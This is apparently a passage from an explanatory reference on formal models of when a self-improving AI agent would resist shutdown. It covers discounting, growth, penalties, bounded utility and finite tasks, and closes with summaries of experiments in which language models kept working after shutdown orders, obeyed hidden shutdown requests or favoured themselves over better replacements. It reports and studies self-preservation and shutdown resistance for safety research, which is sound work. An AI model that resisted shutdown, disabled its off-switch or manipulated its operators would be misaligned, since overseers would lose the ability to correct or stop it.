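
With a fixed cost of 20, faster growth shortens the wait and makes it much more likely that the agent survives until it acts:

| Growth per step | Acts at once if C is below | Steps it waits if C = 20 | Chance it is still running by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | never acts | none |
| 1% | 4.30 | 155 | under 1 in 10 million |
| 2% | 4.98 | 71 | 0.06% |
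| 5% | 8.26 | 19 | 14% |
| 8% | 17.6 | 2 | 81% |
| 10% | 51.5 | 0 | 100% |

At 1 or 2 per cent growth, the intention to resist hardly matters, because the overseers will almost certainly have switched the agent off long before it acts. At 10 per cent, the agent resists immediately.

Growth also stops being equivalent to patience here. A non-growing agent with γ = 0.945 acts at once if C is below 10.49 and never acts if C is above it. The growing agent has the same C* but a different plan, because growth increases its rewards but not the cost, while patience applies to both rewards and cost.

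Economists have a similar rule for irreversible investments, such as building a factory or opening a mine. They call the right to choose when to invest a real option. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (2018) gives the standard solution, which is to invest once the ratio of the project's value to its cost reaches a critical boundary. For the growing agent, the project is a secure future, and the boundary at 5 per cent growth is about 2.08 times C. In the standard investment models the project's value moves unpredictably, whereas this agent has a reason to wait even though it knows exactly how fast it will grow.

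That reason disappears if the cost grows as fast as the reward. C then always equals the same number of steps of current reward, and the agent again acts at once or never, depending on whether C is below 10.49. Which case applies depends on what the agent loses by resisting. If it has to stop working for a week, the loss grows with its capability, because a more capable agent would have achieved more in that week. If it loses a particular building full of chips, the loss may stay the same while everything else the agent has at stake grows.

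A chance of failure makes the agent more hesitant, and if that chance falls as the agent improves, it has another reason to wait. Suppose that the overseers permanently switch off an agent whose attempt fails, and that C is deducted from its utility whether the attempt succeeds or fails. With C = 9, 5 per cent growth and an 80 per cent chance of success today, acting now is worth 4.75, less than never acting. If the chance rises by five percentage points per step until success is certain, the agent does best to act after four steps, compared with two if success were certain from the start. It acts after two steps if the chance rises by ten points per step, and after ten if the chance stays at 80 per cent. Rapidly improving odds therefore give the agent a good reason not to act today, but also lead it to act sooner than it would if the odds improved slowly or not at all.

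### Penalties that growth overtakes

Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one whose goals rule out harming or disempowering people, by giving it an extremely large penalty C. If C exceeds anything the agent could gain, Δ is negative and the agent never acts. This works when the reward is constant, because the possible gain then has a maximum. If the reward keeps growing, the possible gain has no maximum, so no fixed penalty can exceed every possible gain.

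If C is raised to 1,000 steps of initial reward, the agent with 5 per cent growth acts after 99 steps, provided it is still running. Raising C to 10,000 postpones this to step 146. Each tenfold increase in the penalty delays the agent by about 47 steps, because its reward takes that long to grow tenfold. With p = 0.1, the agent has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of lasting 99 steps, so in practice the overseers would be safe. But if the chance of shutdown is only 1 per cent per step, a penalty of 1,000 deters the agent for 142 steps, and there is a 24 per cent chance that it is still running by then.

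Thornley raises a similar worry without using a growth model. Training might make an agent dislike tampering with its shutdown button strongly enough for every situation that arises in training. After deployment, the agent might discover an opportunity to achieve its goal to an unprecedented extent, and this could outweigh the dislike. In his account the opportunity comes as a surprise, but it is to be expected if the agent keeps growing and the penalty stays fixed.

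One response is to make the penalty for blocking shutdown infinite relative to everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that once a human has told the agent to shut down, blocking the shutdown is always a worse choice than some alternative. *The Law of Stop* quotes their view that the difference in utility "should be infinitely larger" than the utilities of ordinary tasks. On such a scale, called non-Archimedean, no finite amount of task reward adds up to the penalty. Their argument isn't about self-improvement, but growth is a reason for the requirement, since an agent that improves at a steady rate will eventually outgrow any finite penalty.

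Another response is to train the agent to be impatient. Thornley thinks this is promising but has a drawback, because an agent that cares little about later steps is also less useful. Growth makes the drawback worse, because trainers would have to lower γ to about 0.86 to keep γG at 0.9 when the agent grows by 5 per cent per step. That would bring C* back to 3.74, but the agent would still act at a later step, as its reward outgrew the cost.

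Preventing the agent from ever acting at p = 0.1 would require keeping γG below 0.76, Saklakov's threshold for acting when there is no added penalty. This means a γ of at most 0.72 at 5 per cent growth and about 0.51 at 50 per cent growth. Even this protection is fragile, since the threshold exists only because acting uses up a whole step of reward. An agent that could disable its switch in a moment would have some incentive to do so, however impatient it was.

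### What the calculation assumes

These numbers depend on the assumptions that resisting always succeeds, the shutdown risk stays constant, the agent grows equally fast whether or not it resists, its utility is proportional to its capability, and shutdown is worth zero.

A chance of failure, as above, mostly changes the timing. The shutdown risk matters more, and it would fall over time for an AI like Potapov's, which gradually builds its own industry in space. Suppose p starts at 0.1 and halves with every step, with γ = 0.9 and growth at 5 per cent as before. Never acting is then worth about 15.1 instead of 6.69, and C* falls from 10.49 to about 2.1. That is lower than the C* of 3.74 with no growth and a constant risk. If the process that raises an agent's reward also makes it safe from shutdown, faster improvement could therefore weaken its incentive to resist.

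The result also depends heavily on the assumption that growth is equal on both paths, as the chess machine example showed when the machine's improvement depended on its owners' data centre. The reward can grow without limit only because utility is proportional to capability. An agent that gains less utility from each successive improvement would have less to gain from the distant steps that make C* so large here.

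The last assumption, that shutdown is worth zero, rules out an agent that sometimes does better by stopping. In Saklakov's model, shutdown is a random event that gives the agent no information. Thorstad points out that a human's request to shut down is evidence, since people tend to make such requests when they expect something to go badly wrong. An agent that cares about the same outcomes as they do may conclude from the request that continuing would be worth less than zero.

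## Agents that value each further gain less

In the calculations so far, an agent that became twice as capable collected twice the utility. For many goals, though, each further unit adds less utility than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A person's tenth warm coat, for example, adds very little compared with the first.

A number θ, the curvature of the utility function, describes how quickly further gains lose value. If A is the agent's capability, starting at 1, a standard family of functions is

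u(A) = 1 + (A^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

Because of the leading 1, every agent starts with one unit of utility a year, while an agent that overseers have shut down gets zero.

- At θ = 0, u = A. Utility is linear, and every gain counts in full.
- At θ = 1, the formula becomes u = 1 + ln A. Each doubling of capability adds the same 0.69, and utility can rise without limit.
- At θ = 2, u = 2 − 1/A. The first doubling adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25, and no amount of capability can raise utility above 2.

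Every θ above 1 puts such a ceiling on utility, and economists then call the utility function bounded.

### What removing the risk is worth

Suppose that each agent discounts at ρ = 0.05 a year, faces a shutdown risk of λ = 0.05 and grows exponentially, so that A = e^(gt). The chance that overseers have switched it off by year t is 1 − e^(−λt). Before subtracting any cost, removing the risk is therefore worth

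∫ e^(−ρt) (1 − e^(−λt)) u(A) dt,

which gives

- θ = 0: 1/(ρ − g) − 1/(ρ + λ − g)
- θ = 1: 1/ρ + g/ρ² − 1/(ρ + λ) − g/(ρ + λ)²
- θ = 2: 2/ρ − 1/(ρ + g) − 2/(ρ + λ) + 1/(ρ + λ + g).

The table gives the results, in years of initial utility. (These and all later figures for the three agents are this reference's own.)

| Growth rate g | Linear (θ = 0) | Logarithmic (θ = 1) | Bounded (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
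| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.04 | 83 | 22 | 16 |
| 0.08 | infinite | 34 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 160 | 19.8 |

(At g = 0.5 the integral for the linear agent is infinite, but Δ itself is undefined, for the reason given earlier.)

Faster growth raises the gain in every column, but the bounded agent's gain never exceeds 20. More than half of its possible increase occurs by 4 per cent growth, and going from 8 to 50 per cent adds only 2. Curvature hardly matters when growth is very slow. Raising g from zero to 0.1 per cent adds about 0.3 for all three agents, because none gets far from its starting point before discounting makes later gains negligible.

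Logarithmic utility keeps the value of survival finite at any steady growth rate, but not for every growth curve. The logarithm of doubly exponential growth is ordinary exponential growth, so the value is infinite if the rate of that exponential growth is at least ρ. Only a bound on utility rules out infinite values for every curve. The bounded agent's utility, 2 − e^(−gt), is the same as the earlier ceiling curve with K = 2, so bounding utility has the same effect on the calculation as a ceiling on capability.

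A fixed penalty can also permanently deter an agent with bounded utility from resisting, whereas in Saklakov's model growth eventually outweighed the penalty. A penalty of 21 units of utility is enough to stop the bounded agent from ever resisting, at any growth rate. With a penalty of 1,000 units and growth of 4 per cent, resisting becomes better than never resisting after 62 years for the linear agent and about 2,400 years for the logarithmic one.

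### Costs in utility and costs in resources

That protection works only if the penalty for resisting is a loss of utility. If resisting uses up resources instead, curvature has the opposite effect. Let A now stand for the resources an agent uses in a year. Losing half of them for one year lowers the bounded agent's utility by 1 when A = 1, but by only 0.01 when A = 100. Once the agent has grown rich, it therefore gives up little utility by using resources to stay switched on.

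Charles Jones, whose growth model Ord used, has a measure of this exchange. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, defines the value of a year of life as

v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where c is a person's consumption and u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of it. It gives the value of living through a year as a multiple of that year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

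v is 1 for the linear agent, 1 + ln A for the logarithmic agent and 2A − 1 for the bounded agent. Suppose each can give up some of this year's resources to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the year. When A = 1, all three would give up about 1 per cent. When A = 100, the linear agent would still give up 1 per cent, but the logarithmic agent would give up 5 per cent and the bounded agent 67 per cent. An overseer who observed only how much the agents used to protect themselves would conclude that growth had strengthened the bounded agent's incentive most.

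### Risking survival to grow faster

In the calculations above, the agent grew at rate g whatever it did about its off-switch. It might instead have to risk its survival to grow. Suppose an agent is safe from shutdown but has stopped improving, so its future is worth 20. It can install an upgrade that will either destroy it at once or make it grow at rate g from then on. The highest chance of destruction it should accept is 1 − 20/V, where V is the value of surviving with growth.

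| Growth after the upgrade | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 44% | 31% |
| 50% | anything below 100% | 91% | 48% |
| No limit on the rate | anything below 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 50% |

So the linear agent strongly avoids risks to its survival if it is already growing fast, but readily accepts them if it can grow fast only by taking them. "Faster improvement makes agents value survival more" is true in the first situation and badly misleading in the second. The bounded agent's willingness to take risks changes less in both. It starts at half of its maximum utility, so even instant, unlimited growth could only double the value of its future, and it would never accept a risk of death above one half.

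Economists have studied this trade for humanity as a whole, with AI as the source of both growth and danger. In Jones's simplest model, a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a one per cent chance per year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years' worth of growth and risk to take, and all of it arrives at once. It should add years until v equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here.

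Since v starts at 6, it has to rise by 4 to reach 10. With logarithmic utility, it rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years of running the AI and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2 (Jones writes γ for θ), consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is below v's starting value. Life is then already too valuable to justify the risk, and society shouldn't run the AI at all under either utility function.

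Jones keeps the growth rate at 10 per cent in these examples. If the growth rate varies while the annual risk stays at one per cent, the effect depends on θ (this reference's own calculation). With logarithmic utility, the total risk worth taking rises from 33 per cent at 10 per cent growth to 50 per cent at 20 per cent growth and 61 per cent at 100 per cent growth. With θ = 2, it rises from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent and then falls to 2.6 per cent at the same growth rates. A society with bounded utility soon has most of what growth can give it, and faster growth reduces the number of dangerous years it needs to get there.

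*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a benevolent planner a similar choice. Without transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people), consumption grows at 1.75 per cent a year for ever. With it, consumption grows at between 5 and 40 per cent a year, but the AI takes over decision-making and may cause human extinction. The planner assigns zero utility to both extinction and life at bare subsistence.

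In one version, extinction happens immediately or never. In Jones's version of this, society accepts a one-off risk to raise growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, or to reach infinite consumption at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The figures from Growiec and Prettner are for a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| θ | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, infinite consumption | Growiec and Prettner, 5% growth | Growiec and Prettner, 40% growth |
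|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for Jones) | 35% | 93% | 8.7% | 53% |
| 1.5 | | | 0.11% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.0005% | 0.0012% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | | |

At θ = 0.7, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 40 per cent risk for 5 per cent growth, and any risk short of certainty for growth of 10 per cent or more. Above θ = 1, faster growth still multiplies the acceptable risk by two or three, but the risk remains tiny.

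They also let the danger build up over time. The hazard m is the rate at which extinction threatens at a given moment, and they try two formulas for it:

m = ε ln C and m = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1))).

Here C is consumption (not the cost of resisting), as a multiple of subsistence. With the first formula, the hazard keeps rising, so extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner. For a population that starts at subsistence, the expected time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)), so quadrupling the growth rate halves it. With θ at 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects the AI at every growth rate unless ε is practically zero.

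The second formula caps the hazard at m̄. As growth rises from 5 to 40 per cent, the highest acceptable cap rises from 0.3 to 2 per cent a year with logarithmic utility, and from 0.004 to 0.009 per cent with θ = 1.5. Growiec and Prettner conclude that risk tolerance is higher and responds more to growth when θ is at most 1, and that it stays very low when θ is above 1, however much growth accelerates.

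### Why the two bounded planners differ so much

At θ = 2, Jones's society would accept a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction for 10 per cent growth. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a risk of only about one in 80,000 for growth four times as fast. Both have bounded utility with the same curvature, but they start at different distances from the upper bound.

Jones sets the ceiling on utility so that v equals 6 today, which puts present utility at six-sevenths of its maximum. Even infinite consumption could add only the remaining seventh. Ordinary growth would provide part of that anyway, so the acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent instead of 14. The remaining figures in this paragraph are this reference's own, derived from Growiec and Prettner's published results. Those results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence. With θ = 2, their planner therefore starts within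 0.002 per cent of the ceiling and values a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption. With θ = 1.5, the value is still about 430 years.

Jones's calibration seems more believable for humans, because people who take ordinary risks for money don't behave as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption. The finding that acceptable risk stops rising with growth doesn't depend on which calibration is right, because it follows from the bound. But curvature alone doesn't determine the exact level of that risk, which depends mostly on where the planner starts.

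Patience also has a different effect when utility is bounded. In Growiec and Prettner's figures, a more patient population accepts a higher immediate risk only for θ up to 1, although they state the claim without this limit. At θ = 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, lowering the discount rate from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. Jones finds the same for the jump to infinite consumption, where the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. A patient society with bounded utility has a long, nearly perfect future to lose and little to gain from improving it. Growth acted much like extra patience in Saklakov's model, but here patience makes an agent with bounded utility more careful with its life, while the offer of faster growth makes it slightly less careful.

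The bound doesn't apply to the benefit of lower mortality. If AI also halves the human death rate, from one per cent a year to half a per cent, the acceptable risk at θ = 2 and 10 per cent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so diminishing returns to consumption don't reduce this benefit.

For an artificial agent, the equivalent is trying to remove its shutdown risk when failure would mean immediate destruction. Without growth, all three agents would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of failure, because success doubles the value of their future from 10 to 20. At 4 per cent growth, the linear agent would accept up to 83 per cent, the logarithmic agent 61 and the bounded agent 55. The bounded agent's limit falls to 52 per cent at 50 per cent growth and returns to 50 as growth gets faster still. Growth therefore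 has almost no effect on the risk the bounded agent will take to stay on, which is high at every growth rate.

### Whether an artificial agent's utility would have a bound

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1 because most estimates of human risk aversion lie there. An artificial agent could have any curvature. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and counts each one equally, its utility is linear. If it wants to win the largest possible share of its chess games, its utility has a bound, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. (Having a bound is different from having a goal that an agent can complete. An agent that earns up to 2 units every year always has another year to lose.)

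In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment that fits its observations. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are well defined only when the function is bounded. With an unbounded function, the utility under some hypotheses grows faster than their probability shrinks. If the nth hypothesis has probability 1/2ⁿ and would yield 3ⁿ units of utility, it contributes 1.5ⁿ to the expected utility, and the sum grows without limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to an agent that goes on acting and observing. If its utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined.

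Even if such an agent were improving slowly or not at all, its Δ would have no definite value, because the agent would still give some probability to hypotheses on which it improves explosively. Logarithmic utility wouldn't help, since on other hypotheses there is enough growth to overwhelm the logarithm.

I think this is a better argument about what a designer should build than about what anyone will build. A real system doesn't consider every computable hypothesis. It can have unbounded utility and still choose between actions if it ignores very improbable outcomes or plans only a few years ahead, because either cut-off serves the same purpose as a bound on utility.

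A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee that a best choice exists. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/n units of utility for pressing a button at step n, and nothing if it never presses it. Its utility never exceeds 1, but pressing one step later is always better, so no plan is optimal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, by requiring utility to be continuous. This roughly means that events far enough in the future must make little difference to utility. Bounded yearly utility with discounting, as used in the examples here, meets the requirement.

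Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that diverse utility functions, with a narrow class of exceptions, make agents risk-averse about resources: they prefer a secure smaller amount to a gamble with a higher average. Such an agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a conflict. If he is right, the linear agent is unusual. But risk aversion doesn't require bounded utility. The logarithmic agent is also risk-averse, and the risk it would accept kept rising with growth.

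Developers could also try to create a bound deliberately. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly further wealth loses value. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear in resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With α = 0.01, an offer worth about $394 is enough, even if the AI sees only a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay. The prize for rebelling could grow a billionfold without changing that figure.

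Forethought argues that although these preferences look odd, a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon them, because they satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and nobody could exploit them through a series of losing trades. It is less certain that training can produce them, because developers can offer an AI gambles over hundreds of dollars but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over. Forethought reports early experiments on language models in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

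Forethought acknowledges that even a perfectly trained AI of this kind would rebel if it thought it was more likely to succeed than to be paid. Self-improvement could raise an AI's chance of success to that point, and the bound on its utility would not prevent this.

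## Agents with a finite task, and the shutdown experiments on language models

Even the agent with bounded utility always had another year of reward to lose, but an agent with a single job loses nothing from being shut down once the job is done. Faster improvement lets it finish sooner, which can weaken its incentive to resist shutdown.

### How long a fixed amount of work takes

Suppose an agent has to complete W units of work. It starts at k units a year, and this capacity grows at rate g. Its utility is 1 if it ever finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and it doesn't mind how long the work takes. After t years it has completed k(e^(gt) − 1)/g units, so it finishes after

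T = ln(1 + gW/k)/g

years, or W/k years without growth. The physicist Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived the same formula for how long a finite resource lasts when people use it at a steadily growing rate. Here the resource is the work that remains.

With a shutdown risk of λ, the agent has a chance of e^(−λT) of running long enough to finish. If it removes the risk, it finishes for certain. Before subtracting any cost, removing the risk is therefore worth 1 − e^(−λT). The table uses W = 100, k = 1 and λ = 0.01. (All calculations about the finite-task agent are this reference's own.)

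| Growth rate g | Years to finish | Gain in the chance of finishing | Gain if the agent discounts at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 36 | 30% | 5.0% |
| 0.15 | 18 | 17% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 8% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5% | 3.6% |

In the third column, faster improvement weakens the self-preservation incentive at every step. In the earlier models, faster improvement strengthened the incentive because it added most to distant rewards, which the shutdown risk threatens most. The finite-task agent has no distant rewards, so faster improvement only shortens the period in which its overseers might switch it off too soon.

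The last column shows how much this depends on patience. For an agent that discounts at 5 per cent a year, finishing in a century is worth less than a hundredth of finishing today, so the slowest improver has almost nothing to protect. The incentive rises with growth at first, because the task becomes worth finishing, then falls once growth passes about 15 per cent, because the task becomes quick to finish. A deadline has a more abrupt effect. If the work counts only when the agent finishes within 50 years, an agent growing at less than about 2.5 per cent can't finish in time and has no reason to stay on. Just above that rate, removing the risk is worth 39 percentage points, and the gain shrinks as growth increases further.

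The size of the task matters too, because overseers may well give bigger jobs to agents that improve faster. Keeping the agent with 5 per cent growth busy for 100 years would take about 29 times as much work, and its gain would then be 63 per cent again. With less work, it has a weaker incentive than the agent that doesn't grow.

Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on whether resisting reduces its utility directly or only delays its task. If resisting reduces its utility by 0.2, equivalent to a 20-percentage-point drop in its chance of finishing, it resists only if it grows at less than about 11 per cent. Finishing late doesn't itself reduce its utility. Suppose the agent must stop working for ten years to remove the risk of shutdown, and overseers can still switch it off during that time. The agents that need 100 or 36 years for the task would accept the delay, but the one that needs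 7.9 years would do better to keep working.

If a failed attempt means immediate destruction, the agent would accept a chance of failure up to the gain in the third column, which is 63 per cent without growth, 30 per cent at g = 0.05 and 8 per cent at g = 0.5. The bounded agent accepted a risk of roughly one half at every growth rate, because it always had more years of utility to protect.

This agent also has no reason to delay removing the risk. It gains less from doing so as less work remains, so it either removes the risk at the start or never does.

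### Refusing a single order

The calculation changes if the agent is ordered at the start to shut down immediately. Suppose that refusing does not change the later risk of shutdown. The agent has no chance of finishing if it obeys. If it refuses, its chance is e^(−λT), which is 37 per cent without growth, 70 per cent at g = 0.05 and 92 per cent at g = 0.5.

Faster improvement gives the same agent less reason to remove the standing risk of shutdown and more reason to refuse a particular order to stop. Progress on the task has the same two effects, because an agent near the end of its work gains little from disabling its off-switch but would lose a lot by obeying an order to stop. Most experiments on language models test the response to an order.

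### When the agent counts its task as finished

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when it has finished. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, explains why this is a large assumption, using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm, and it gets the highest possible utility, 1, as soon as the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full. But its camera or memory might be faulty, so it never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to having succeeded. Another bucket of water always raises the probability a little, so the broomstick keeps pouring until it has flooded the workshop.

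An agent like this always has some reason to stay on, but the reason weakens as it becomes surer that it has finished. If it is 99 per cent sure, staying on can raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point. That is enough reason to resist shutdown if resisting has no downside, but not if the downside is greater than a hundredth of the task's value. Self-improvement can't reduce the incentive to zero unless it also helps the agent settle its doubts.

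To prevent endless checking, a designer needs a rule that lets the agent stop before it is certain. Arbital suggests making the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 instead of looking for the best one. The broomstick can then stop once it is reasonably sure the cauldron is full.

In the example above, however, leaving the shutdown risk in place meets a standard of 0.95 only if the agent can finish within about five years, which requires growth of about 87 per cent a year. For a slower improver, removing the risk may be the only plan that meets the standard. A faster improver can meet the standard without disabling its switch, but the rule doesn't require this, since disabling the switch also meets the standard. Arbital makes the same point with the example of filling a cauldron, where the threshold permits flooding the whole workshop because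 that also fills the cauldron.

The limit also has to apply to every part of the system. Arbital gives the example of a component that breaks this condition by trying to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. Meeting the condition could be the main difficulty for a self-improving agent, because an open-ended drive to improve would keep it working after the cauldron was full. The agent also must not care about later tasks. If its overseers always have another job for it and it values finishing all of them, it has an incentive to preserve itself indefinitely, like the agents in the earlier models.

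### Language models with unfinished tasks

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading language models a task of this kind, in an experiment that Thorstad describes in detail. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

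OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task. Only an instruction that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 per cent.

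Thorstad isn't surprised by the high initial rates of refusal, because the researchers asked the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. A finite-task agent in that position would also refuse the shutdown order, unless disobeying carried a penalty.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to an earlier version of the work. They argued that the models were resolving unclear instructions rather than trying to survive. In Thorstad's account, the team added an explanation of how to comply to instructions that gave shutdown priority, and resistance fell to zero in the three leading models they tested. It stayed at zero when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The models also always complied when the request to shut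 down came only after they had handed in their answers.

Full compliance after the task is consistent with the finite-task calculation, since an agent that has finished its task loses nothing by being shut down, but it is equally consistent with plain obedience. In the replacement condition, clear instructions had already brought resistance to zero, so the prospect of a better replacement could not have lowered it further. The threat of replacement didn't bring resistance back, but this condition can't show whether a model resists less when its replacement is better.

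Thorstad has four objections to treating Schlatter and colleagues' results as evidence that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down. Continuing the maths problems harmed nobody, the evidence comes from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it. The first objection matters less here than it does to Thorstad, who is asking about existential catastrophes. The fourth is weaker evidence about incentives than it appears, because a model may have some reason to finish its task and a stronger reason to follow a clear instruction. Its behaviour would then show only which reason was stronger, and the instruction may have stopped the resistance without changing what the model stood to gain by resisting.

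### Tests of newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. They took recordings of AI agents in the middle of programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked each of seven models to respond as if it were the agent. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They used 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

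The models could ask for a signature check to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. With this option, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In separate runs, the researchers removed the signature check, or hid an unauthorised shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task.

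| Language model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench with signature check | Without signature check | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Several factors affect these rates. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of unsigned requests but none of those it could check, which looks more like caution about the source than attachment to the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so its rate may be low because it tends to obey any text that tells it to stop.

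Models sometimes explained their resistance with reasons a finite-task agent would have. Biyani and colleagues used another AI system to classify the models' explanations. The stated reason was that the task took priority in 12 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 26 per cent on SWE-chat. In a further 5 to 14 per cent, it was to finish or submit nearly complete work. Kimi K3 once confirmed that a request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. On Terminal-Bench, doubts about the request were more common than either reason, at 39 per cent. On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in about half the cases. The researchers acknowledge that a stated reason may not be the real one.

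The wording of the requests offers a better test, because one of the six said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Finishing is then worth nothing, so a finite-task agent would have no reason to continue. This request produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of tasks. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a bare instruction to stop. However, the rate there was only 0.4 per cent for a request from a human overseer that didn't mention cancellation, so the value of the task can't be the whole explanation.

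One request told the agent to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, but some models responded by hurrying. Without the signature check, this request produced more non-compliance than any other, 21 per cent on SWE-bench and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench. An agent that can finish before the shutdown has no need to prevent it, and a faster agent will more often be able to finish in time.

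If models treated unfinished work as the finite-task agent does, refusals should become more common, or at least no rarer, as the work advances. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. On SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent. Much of the difference on Terminal-Bench comes from Qwen 3.8, which often dismissed early requests as suspicious but dismissed later ones far less often. The evidence for the prediction is mixed, and position in a recording is only a rough guide to how much work remains.

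Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests whether a model obeys a request, not whether it would try to prevent one. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. Their results are therefore evidence about the incentive to refuse an order, but they leave open whether a model would act to remove a standing risk. The finite-task calculation predicts that faster improvement weakens the incentive to remove such a risk.

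### When the replacement is better

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues at Sapienza University in Rome gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another. They varied how much better the replacement was, with its average benchmark score up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The researchers counted self-preservation only when the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, although the scores were the same both times.

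The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4 built to answer quickly without extended reasoning. It was highest when the replacement led by less than 2 points, and fell as the lead grew. When the lead was small, models playing the old system often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

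The models may care about the work and accept replacement once another system would clearly do it better. But a wide gap also makes the right answer more obvious, so it is harder for a model to simply argue for whichever role it has. When the researchers asked models to judge as outsiders, the models also often kept the old system if the new one's lead was small, so some of the reluctance is ordinary caution about upgrades. That caution is a weaker explanation for the reversal between roles.

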